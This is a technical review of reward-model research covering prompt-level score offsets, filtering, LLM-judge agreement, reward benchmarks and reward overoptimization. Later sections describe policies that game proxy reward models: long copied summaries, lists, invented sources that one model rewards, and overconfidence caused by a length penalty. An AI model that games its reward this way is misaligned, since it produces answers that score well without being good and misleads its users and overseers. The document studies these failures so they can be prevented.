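Squared error on ratings splits into a term for the gaps within a prompt and a term for the prompt's average. This makes it possible to change what a model learns about levels and leave the rest of the training alone. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained three versions of a reward model on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts with four rated responses each. One had the correct average rating for each prompt as a target, one had averages shuffled among the prompts, and one had no target for the average. All three used the same starting model, data order and settings, and the researchers repeated the experiment with five random seeds and two model sizes. They tested the models on 1,123 other prompts, where random selection averages 2.850:

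| Parameters | Target for the prompt's average | Mean rating of the selected 30% | Within-prompt accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | Correct | 3.345 | 75.3% |
| 1.7 billion | Shuffled | 3.234 | 74.7% |
| 1.7 billion | None | 3.226 | 76.1% |
| 0.6 billion | Correct | 3.297 | 73.4% |
| 0.6 billion | Shuffled | 3.175 | 73.7% |
| 0.6 billion | None | 3.202 | 74.2% |

At both sizes, the version without a target for the average ranked responses within a prompt best, but the version with correct averages selected better data with every seed. For the larger model, correct averages raised the gain over random selection by about a third. A developer who chose between the two versions by within-prompt accuracy would have picked the wrong one for filtering.

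A second experiment used 6,667 preference pairs from HelpSteer2 and added a model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. The test used the 378 HelpSteer validation prompts. With 1.7 billion parameters, the version with correct averages selected responses with a mean rating of 3.22. The Bradley-Terry model's selection averaged 3.04, which was about half as large a gain over random selection. Their within-prompt accuracies were much closer, at 68.1% and 66.8%, a difference within sampling error. This result supports the recommendation in *HelpSteer2-Preference* to use regression models for filtering by score, which that paper hadn't tested.

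In this experiment, the version with correct averages also ranked responses within prompts best, ahead of the versions with shuffled averages (66.4%) and no averages (65.0%). Only the first experiment, then, showed a conflict between ranking and selection. Correct averages still had a larger advantage over shuffled ones when selecting across prompts (0.078 points) than when picking the best of four responses to each prompt, where the advantage of 0.021 points was not clearly above zero.

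Averages helped with HelpSteer2 even though almost none of the variation in its ratings is between prompts. The average of two ratings still varies from pair to pair, even if the two are unrelated. When a pair happens to contain two good responses, its average is high, and the target trains the network to score both highly. The network can learn this from the responses themselves and apply it to new prompts.

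### From better data to better models

None of these results shows that a language model trained on the selected data would improve. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ran a preliminary test of this. They selected 30% of a pool of preference data by raw score and 30% by centered score, and the two sets shared a bit under half of their contents. They then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter language model on each set with DPO.

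The resulting models won only 50% to 51% of comparisons against the untrained starting model, and neither of two judge models preferred one of them to the other. Training had almost no measurable effect, so this result doesn't show that the two filters are equally good. The judges were also unreliable. When the researchers swapped the order of the two responses, one judge made the same choice on only 22% to 27% of prompts and the other on 8% to 12%.

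The gains from better selection are modest and come from small data sets. A gain of 0.12 points on a 0-to-4 scale could matter a lot to the trained model or not at all, depending on how sensitive training is to a few poor examples. A filter that favors prompts with good responses also changes the mix of prompts. If those prompts are the easy ones, the language model would get less practice on hard ones, and the average rating of the selected set wouldn't show this.

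### High overall agreement, weak choices within a prompt

Information about levels can also make a scorer look better than it is. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) studied 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between chatbots. Each prompt had four responses from Llama models of 70 and 405 billion parameters. GPT-5 scored every response from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared these scores with the dataset's reference labels.

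Over all responses, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the labels, which many developers would accept. After subtracting each prompt's average from both, the correlation was 0.27. Choosing the highest-scored response achieved only 21% of a perfect selector's improvement over random choice. The judge picked the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

The overall correlation is a weighted sum of the correlation between prompt averages and the correlation within prompts:

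r = √(b_S b_O) r_between + √(w_S w_O) r_within

Here b and w are the between-prompt and within-prompt shares of the variance in the judge's scores S and the reference labels O. Landesberg gives between-prompt shares of 74% for the scores and 81% for the labels. The weights are therefore about 0.77 and 0.22, and the formula implies a correlation of about 0.53 between prompt averages. Of the 0.47 correlation, 0.41 comes from agreement about which prompts have good responses and only 0.06 from agreement about which response to a prompt is better.

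Ties made the judge's choices worse. It used only about 20 different scores, so two responses to the same prompt tied 67% of the time. When GPT-5 instead compared two responses directly, ties fell from 60% to 4% on a matched set of pairs, and the share of the possible improvement from selection rose from 21% to 61%. With four responses per prompt and a fixed budget, however, direct comparison did worse than separate scores. Applying an increasing function to the scores raised the overall correlation by 23% on average across five judges, but it hardly changed the improvement from selection because it can't reorder the responses to a prompt.

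The overall correlation also depends on which responses are in the test set. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad response to each prompt, the overall correlation rose to 0.82, although the judge was no better at telling the four original responses apart. On a smaller sample, the overall correlation was higher than the within-prompt correlation for all five judges. GPT-5.2 had the highest within-prompt correlation, at 0.70, and its overall correlation was 0.87.

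The study's judge wasn't trained on preference pairs, so its levels don't come from a Bradley-Terry loss. But any scorer's output can be split into a level for each prompt and differences between responses to that prompt. Suppose the labels are 0.9 and 0.8 for two responses to an easy prompt, and 0.4 and 0.3 for two responses to a hard one. A judge that gives 80 to both easy responses and 40 to both hard ones has an overall correlation of 0.98 with the labels. It would keep the right half of the pool, but it can't choose between the two responses to either prompt. Poolwise measures decisions like keeping half of the pool, which depend on the levels, while Landesberg measures choices within a prompt, which don't.

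Any benefit from comparing a Bradley-Terry reward model's scores across prompts is a by-product of training. Adding a different arbitrary offset to Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B's scores for each prompt would remove that benefit without changing the training loss or any within-prompt ranking. Before filtering with such a model, a developer can have people rate a random sample of the pool and check whether the highest-scoring responses in it are rated better than the rest.

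### What the reward benchmarks test

The standard benchmarks can't replace such a check. RewardBench measures accuracy by comparing responses to the same prompt, so any offset they share cancels. Lambert and colleagues compute the final score by averaging the results for chat, hard chat, safety, reasoning and a group of older preference test sets, which gets half weight because its labels are noisier.

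*RewardBench 2* is harder than RewardBench, and leading models score about 20 points lower on it. Most of its 1,865 prompts come with one correct response and three incorrect ones, so guessing gives 25% accuracy instead of 50%. It also includes 102 questions with several valid answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. These questions test the size of score gaps as well as their direction. A model should score every valid answer above every invalid one, by a margin larger than the spread among the valid ones.

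Suppose a model scores the valid answers "red" and "green" 3 and 2.5, and the invalid answer "brown" 1. The smallest gap between a valid and an invalid answer is 1.5 and the spread among the valid ones is 0.5, so the model meets both conditions. If it scored "red" 6, the order would still be right, but the spread of 3.5 would be larger than the gap. Adding 100 to all three scores would change neither result, so this test doesn't measure the prompt's level either.

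The team reports that results on the benchmark correlate strongly with performance in best-of-n sampling and give a useful signal for PPO training. Both uses depend on score gaps between responses to the same prompt, which the benchmark measures. Filtering also compares responses across prompts. Among nine scorers that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski compared, the one with the highest RewardBench accuracy selected HelpSteer responses that averaged 0.04 to 0.09 points below the best selection. Choosing the scorer by the quality of its selection on half of the prompts, instead of by within-prompt accuracy, gained 0.04 points on the other half. That gain came from a few prompts, since it vanished when they left out the 57 with four equal ratings.

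### Reporting a mean reward

When one reward model scores two language models on the same prompts, the offsets cancel from the difference in mean reward, but the same difference can correspond to different predicted win rates. Suppose model A leads model B by an average of 1 point. If A leads by 1 on every prompt, the reward model predicts that people will prefer A's response 73% of the time. If A leads by 10 on one prompt in ten and ties on the others, it predicts 55%. A developer should therefore also report the predicted win rate, or the share of prompts on which each model scores higher.

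Comparing average scores across different prompts can mislead even when human ratings show no difference. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split the single-turn HelpSteer2 prompts into a shorter and a longer half. All seventeen reward models and judges gave lower average scores to responses to the longer prompts, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations, and for fifteen the difference was too large to attribute to sampling noise. Human ratings differed by only 0.05 standard deviations, which is consistent with no difference. A language model tested on the longer prompts would have looked slightly worse for reasons unrelated to its answers. Two splits by topic changed the averages by less than 0.15 standard deviations.

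They also simulated a leaderboard on which five language models answered different subsets of the prompts. Across 20 random assignments of subsets to models, the ranking by mean reward differed from the ranking on all prompts between 0 and 12 times, depending on the reward model. Subtracting a reference average from the scores didn't clearly bring the rankings closer to those of a judge model that saw every response. The subtraction removes an offset, but a model assigned prompts it handles well still has an advantage.

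The same caution applies to a curve of mean reward during training. If a developer adds mathematics prompts halfway through, the curve may jump because the reward model scores mathematics at a different level. Scoring every checkpoint on one fixed set of prompts avoids this. Landesberg accepts overall measures of agreement for comparing whole models across many prompts, but warns that a biased judge can still favor one of them. Unlike an offset, this bias doesn't cancel, because it depends on the responses. A model whose style the scorer rates highly would lead on any set of prompts.

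## Reward models that agree on the data and diverge under optimization

Two reward models can predict every recorded choice equally well and still rank new responses to the same prompt differently, because preference data do not determine the scores of responses that are very different from those annotators compared. Unlike a prompt offset, this undetermined part of the score varies between responses to the same prompt, and training moves the policy towards responses where it happens to be high.

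### Two reward models with the same loss

Suppose a policy writes detailed or brief answers and sometimes cites an invented source. Two reward models each give 1 point for detail, but model 1 subtracts 2 points for an invented source and model 2 adds 2. No answer in the preference data cites an invented source, so the two models have the same training loss and accuracy on held-out pairs from the same collection.

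Assume that model 1's scores are the true rewards. The reference model writes a detailed answer half the time and, independently, invents a source once in every thousand answers. If a developer uses model 2 as the reward, the KL-regularized optimum is:

| β | Detailed answers | Answers with an invented source | Average score from model 2 | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 50% | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
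| 1 | 73% | 0.7% | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 5% | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| 0.25 | 98% | 75% | 2.48 | −0.52 |

As β falls, model 2's average score keeps rising, while the true reward rises and then collapses. This is overoptimization of the policy against a fixed reward model. With model 1 as the reward, the true reward would reach 0.98 at β = 0.25. Subtracting a baseline or centering the scores wouldn't help, because only some answers to a prompt get the extra 2 points.

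Eisenstein and colleagues call this problem underspecification, a term they take from D'Amour and colleagues' broader study of machine learning. Models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution behave differently outside it.

### Measuring the decline with a gold model

Measuring overoptimization requires the true reward of responses that no annotator has seen. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the annotators with a large "gold" reward model, trained smaller proxy models on its choices, and used its scores as the true reward. As Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias summarize the main finding in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026), the gold score first rose in proportion to the square root of the policy's KL divergence from the reference model, and then fell. Larger proxies and more preference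 data reduced overoptimization, but Gao and colleagues found no simple law for the effect of data.

Coste and colleagues used the same design with a gold model of 7 billion parameters, proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion, and a policy of 1.4 billion. They also flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. Policies optimized against a single proxy overoptimized it. They then combined five proxies that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples, the gold score did not decline when they took the minimum of the five scores or penalized their variance. With noisy labels, it still declined when they took the mean.

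They report that ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% without label noise and 75% with it. These percentages depend on the gold model's arbitrary zero, but the shape of the curves doesn't. With PPO, the cautious rules reduced the decline, and adding a KL coefficient of 0.01 eliminated the rest. A single proxy needed a coefficient of 0.2, which greatly reduced performance.

### Twenty-five reward models for each task

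Eisenstein and colleagues studied the problem with human preference data. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes. Models of the same size differed only in the random seed, which determined the initial parameters and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. Two tasks used human comparisons, one of Reddit summaries and the other of assistant replies. The third used labels on single texts to train models that judge whether a news summary is faithful to the article.

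The table shows the average held-out accuracy of the 25 models, with its standard deviation, and how often two of them picked the same response out of 16:

| Task and size | Held-out accuracy | Same pick, same pretraining seed | Same pick, different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 65.8% ± 0.3 | 70% | 45% |
| Summaries, 770 million | 69.3% ± 0.7 | 65% | 39% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 71.4% ± 0.8 | 57% | 40% |
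| Dialogue, 220 million | 66.7% ± 0.7 | 62% | 41% |
| Dialogue, 770 million | 68.5% ± 0.4 | 58% | 41% |
| Dialogue, 3 billion | 69.2% ± 0.6 | 55% | 44% |

The reward models' accuracy varied by less than a percentage point, but two models with different pretraining seeds chose the same response less than half the time, compared with 6% for random picks. Agreement fell as the number of candidates grew. For the largest summarization reward models with different pretraining seeds, it was 78% with two candidates and 26% with 64.

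Different picks do little harm if the two responses are about equally good, so it also matters how the other models scored each pick. When one of the largest summary models picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its pick 2.21 points higher than a random summary. The gain was 1.96 points when scored by models with the same pretraining seed and 1.68 when scored by models with other pretraining seeds. Each model therefore selected partly for its own error, and models with the same pretraining seed shared some of that error.

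The reward models disagreed more as reinforcement learning went on, particularly when the KL coefficient was small. Every 2,000 steps, the team sampled five summaries per prompt from the policy and measured the rank correlation between pairs of reward models. The correlation was lower for pairs with different pretraining seeds than for pairs that shared one.

### Which of these measurements depend on the offset

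Comparison accuracy, agreement between picks and rank correlation all compare responses to the same prompt, so the reward models in the table really do disagree about which response is better.

The offset also doesn't affect the gains of 2.21, 1.96 and 1.68. Eisenstein and colleagues used a larger T5 reward model as the evaluator and reported its average scores, but only the differences in these scores between policies are meaningful. They also reported win rates, the share of prompts on which the evaluator scores the new policy's response above the starting policy's. The offset doesn't affect win rates either.

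The faithfulness models were trained on labels for single texts, so their scores have no undetermined offset. Policies trained against them still learned to write poor summaries that scored well.

### What ensembles remove and what they share

Eisenstein and colleagues combined five reward models that differed either in pretraining seed or only in fine-tuning seed. The table gives win rates against the starting policy for the mean of the scores from the largest models:

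| Task | Single reward model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, best of 64 | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Dialogue, best of 32 | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

Ensembles helped more in reinforcement learning when the reward models were small. With 220-million-parameter reward models on the summarization task, lowering the KL coefficient from 0.1 to 0.01 reduced the evaluator's average score by 1.39 for a single reward model and by 0.45 for the mean of five models pretrained with different seeds. The ensemble reduced the decline but did not prevent it, a more negative result than Coste and colleagues had found with a gold model. The evaluator's scores may also have been too high, because it was trained on the same preference data. Evaluation with PaLM 2, a separate language model that was not trained on those data, showed more overoptimization.

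All members of the ensemble shared some errors. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies were lists, which suggests that the comparisons gave little reason to favor lists. After reinforcement learning against three of the five reward models, or against the ensemble, about half of the replies were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied much more of the post, although the preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. Policies trained for faithfulness wrote short summaries with few numbers, and such summaries are hard to get wrong.

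Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much averaging can help. If J models have errors with variance v and average correlation ρ, the error of their mean has variance

v(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

Suppose each reward model's error has variance v and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ. The average score of five models then has error variance 0.2v if ρ is 0, 0.6v if ρ is 0.5, and 0.92v if ρ is 0.9. Adding more models never brings it below ρv. If the errors don't have heavy tails, there is an upper bound on the true quality lost by picking the response with the highest average score out of n. The bound grows with the standard deviation of the average's error and with √(log n). It doesn't depend on the prompt offset, which is the same for every response to a prompt and so cancels.

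Disagreement within the ensemble doesn't reveal a shared error. Adding any quantity h(x, y) that varies between responses to the true quality, and subtracting it from every model's error, leaves all the scores unchanged. If all five models score lists 2 points higher, lists may be better or all five models may be wrong. Afrin and Shihab prove that telling these cases apart requires an outside measure of quality. Noise in that measure can't be distinguished from an error shared by all the models. Two outside measures with unrelated errors would solve this, but such measures are hard to find.

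Five public reward models chose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems in a test of the combination rules. The mean of their scores picked a correct answer on 10.0% of the problems, compared with 7.5% for the best single model. Always picking a correct answer when one was available would have given 37%. No weighting rule clearly beat the plain mean, and the differences were small because the model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time. In a separate test, four models reduced the error variance about as much as 1.5 independent models would.

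### How much optimization the data can support

Aouad and colleagues ask how far a policy should move from the reference model, given the number of comparisons. In their mathematical model, every possible response has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and each response is a suitable answer to the prompt with probability p. The developer has M comparisons, and the policy's KL divergence from the reference model is at most K. The average gain in true reward over the reference model is then at most

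s √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The K inside the minimum reflects how much any policy can gain by moving a limited distance. The other term reflects the data, since M comparisons cover at most 2M responses and carry no information about the rest. On average, the policy therefore can't do better than the best suitable response among those covered. The expected maximum of N draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s grows roughly as s√(2 log N).

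The gain therefore grows very slowly with data. If p = 1 and K is large, the limit is 3.8s with 600 comparisons and 5.2s with 300,000. Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises the justified KL divergence by only about 2.3.

They also prove that a suitable dataset can guarantee a gain of at least

c s √(min{K, log(p√(2M))})

provided that p√(2M) is at least 4. With Bradley-Terry choices, c is a positive number that depends only on T/s, the noise temperature relative to the spread of true rewards. Noise can therefore lower the guaranteed gain, but the gain grows with data and KL budget in the same way. The dataset in the proof compares every pair within one set of about √(2M) responses, whereas real preference data mostly contain isolated pairs.

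The proof uses an ideal reward model that scores each response at its expected true reward given the comparisons. A response that nobody compared gets the average score, so optimization does not favor it. Under this reward model, raising K never lowers the true reward, and the gain levels off. The decline that Gao and colleagues observed thus requires a reward model that scores unfamiliar responses too high, like model 2 in the example.

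Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained Qwen3 proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. They ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 responses each, and recorded the highest gold gain it reached. They measured gains relative to a random response to the same prompt, so offsets cancel. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak gain, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

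The results clearly show diminishing returns, but they don't firmly establish the exact formula. √(log M) and log M have almost the same shape over this range, and with noisy labels log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. M also set the number of prompts, from 2 to 1,000, and the number of training updates, from 1 to 500, so the experiment can't separate their effects from that of the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues leave human labels and actual policy training to future work. They also used the gold scores to find each peak, which a developer couldn't do because they wouldn't have those scores.

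### Choosing a reward model by its accuracy

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, but underspecification makes this unreliable. Hong and colleagues, who proposed the batch penalty described earlier, distinguish four tests by whether the prompts are new and whether the responses come from models that generated none of the training responses. In a random split of a preference dataset, the held-out responses come from the same models as the training responses. Only tests with responses from new models resemble scoring a policy after optimization has changed it.

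In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), training with the most accurate reward model did not necessarily raise the ground-truth reward most, and the best choice of reward model changed with the initial policy. Training with the reward model whose scores varied most raised that model's own score the most, but the ground-truth reward did not rise with it because the model was inaccurate. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated negatively with the quality of the language models trained with it. Accuracy on the prompts used to train the policy was a better guide. Both papers used another reward model as the ground truth, so their results show how poorly accuracy transfers to training but do not measure human satisfaction.

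### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

Since reward models often favor long answers, developers subtract a length penalty from the reward. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that this correction can push the policy towards another flaw that the reward model also favors. Substitution requires features that occur together, as length and caution do because hedging takes extra words. In the example with invented sources, removing the reward for detail would not change how often the policy invents sources, because detail and invented sources are independent under the reference model.

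They trained Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters using GRPO and a Skywork reward model with eight billion, and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens. At 8 points, a 15-token hedge costs 1.2 points. Four runs per setting gave these averages:

| | No penalty | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
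| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Reinforcement learning without the penalty left confidence and factual accuracy at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the overconfidence and the drop in factual accuracy. The experiment doesn't show how much of that drop came from overconfidence and how much from shorter answers having less room to reach the right fact.

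Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed dataset can detect this problem reliably. They construct four reference models and keep the reward model, the correction, the true reward and the test data the same. With the first reference model, the correction succeeds. With the second, it raises the true reward but also changes an unwanted feature. With the other two, the true reward does not improve, and in one of these cases the unwanted feature also changes. The test scores are identical in all four cases, even if the test uses the true rewards, because they don't depend on the reference model.

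The outcomes don't depend on prompt offsets, but a common correction for length does. It estimates how strongly scores rise with length across a pool of prompts and subtracts that trend, and the offsets change the estimate. Lamparth and colleagues give a centered version that avoids this problem.

A published length correction, rerun on several reward models, cut the average strength of the correlation between score and length over all responses on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval from 0.316 to 0.037. Among responses to the same prompt, however, the four strongest reward models ended up favoring shorter ones, and three of them had a stronger length preference than before the correction. On school mathematics problems, all five reward models ended up favoring longer responses, and best-of-n accuracy fell by 3.6 points for one of them.

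A survey of 30 works on such corrections found none that reported enough evidence to show the correction had succeeded. Twelve measured an improvement on the trained policy's own responses but didn't check for a stated list of other unwanted features.

### New comparisons and new assumptions

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) divides the remedies for overoptimization into those that estimate the reward model's uncertainty and those that retrain it. This division doesn't show whether a remedy adds information, since retraining on the same labels adds none.

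Comparisons of the policy's own responses add information about the kinds of response that training has made more common. In the example, about 2 of 1,000 pairs of answers from the reference model would contain exactly one answer that invents a source, compared with about 98 of 1,000 pairs from the policy trained with β = 0.5. If annotators preferred the answer without the invented source in 88% of the pairs where the two were equally detailed, the fitted weight would move from 2 towards −2. The developer would then need to repeat the process, because the retrained policy may shift towards another feature that the data don't cover.

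Choosing which responses to label is harder. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 result by Gleave and Irving that labeling pairs on which an ensemble disagreed did no better than labeling random pairs. This makes sense if all the models share the errors that matter most.

An ensemble trained on the same comparisons gives a compromise between models that fit those comparisons about equally well. If two members give invented sources a weight of 2 and two give −2, the mean is 0, which is safer than 2, but the data don't support it. A larger KL coefficient keeps the policy close to familiar text but doesn't show whether unfamiliar responses are good. In the example, β = 0.5 gives the best result of the three settings, but a developer could learn this only by measuring the true reward. A larger pretrained model adds knowledge from its pretraining text that may help it judge unfamiliar responses, but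 it may also add that text's biases.

Some remedies instead add an assumption. *reWordBench* (2025) penalizes a reward model for scoring a text and its paraphrase differently. The resulting model was more robust to kinds of rewriting not covered in training. According to a language-model judge, policies aligned with it also did better than those aligned with an ordinary reward model. The assumption that wording shouldn't matter is plausible for factual answers but wrong for poems. The penalty also doesn't discourage invented sources, since a paraphrase would keep them. A length penalty likewise adds the developer's judgment about length, which may be right on average but wrong for a question that needs a long answer.

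New comparisons are also limited, because they record what annotators choose. If annotators can't tell an invented source from a real one and find sourced answers more convincing, labelling more of the policy's responses would support model 2's weight. Correcting that weight would require a person or a program to look up the sources.
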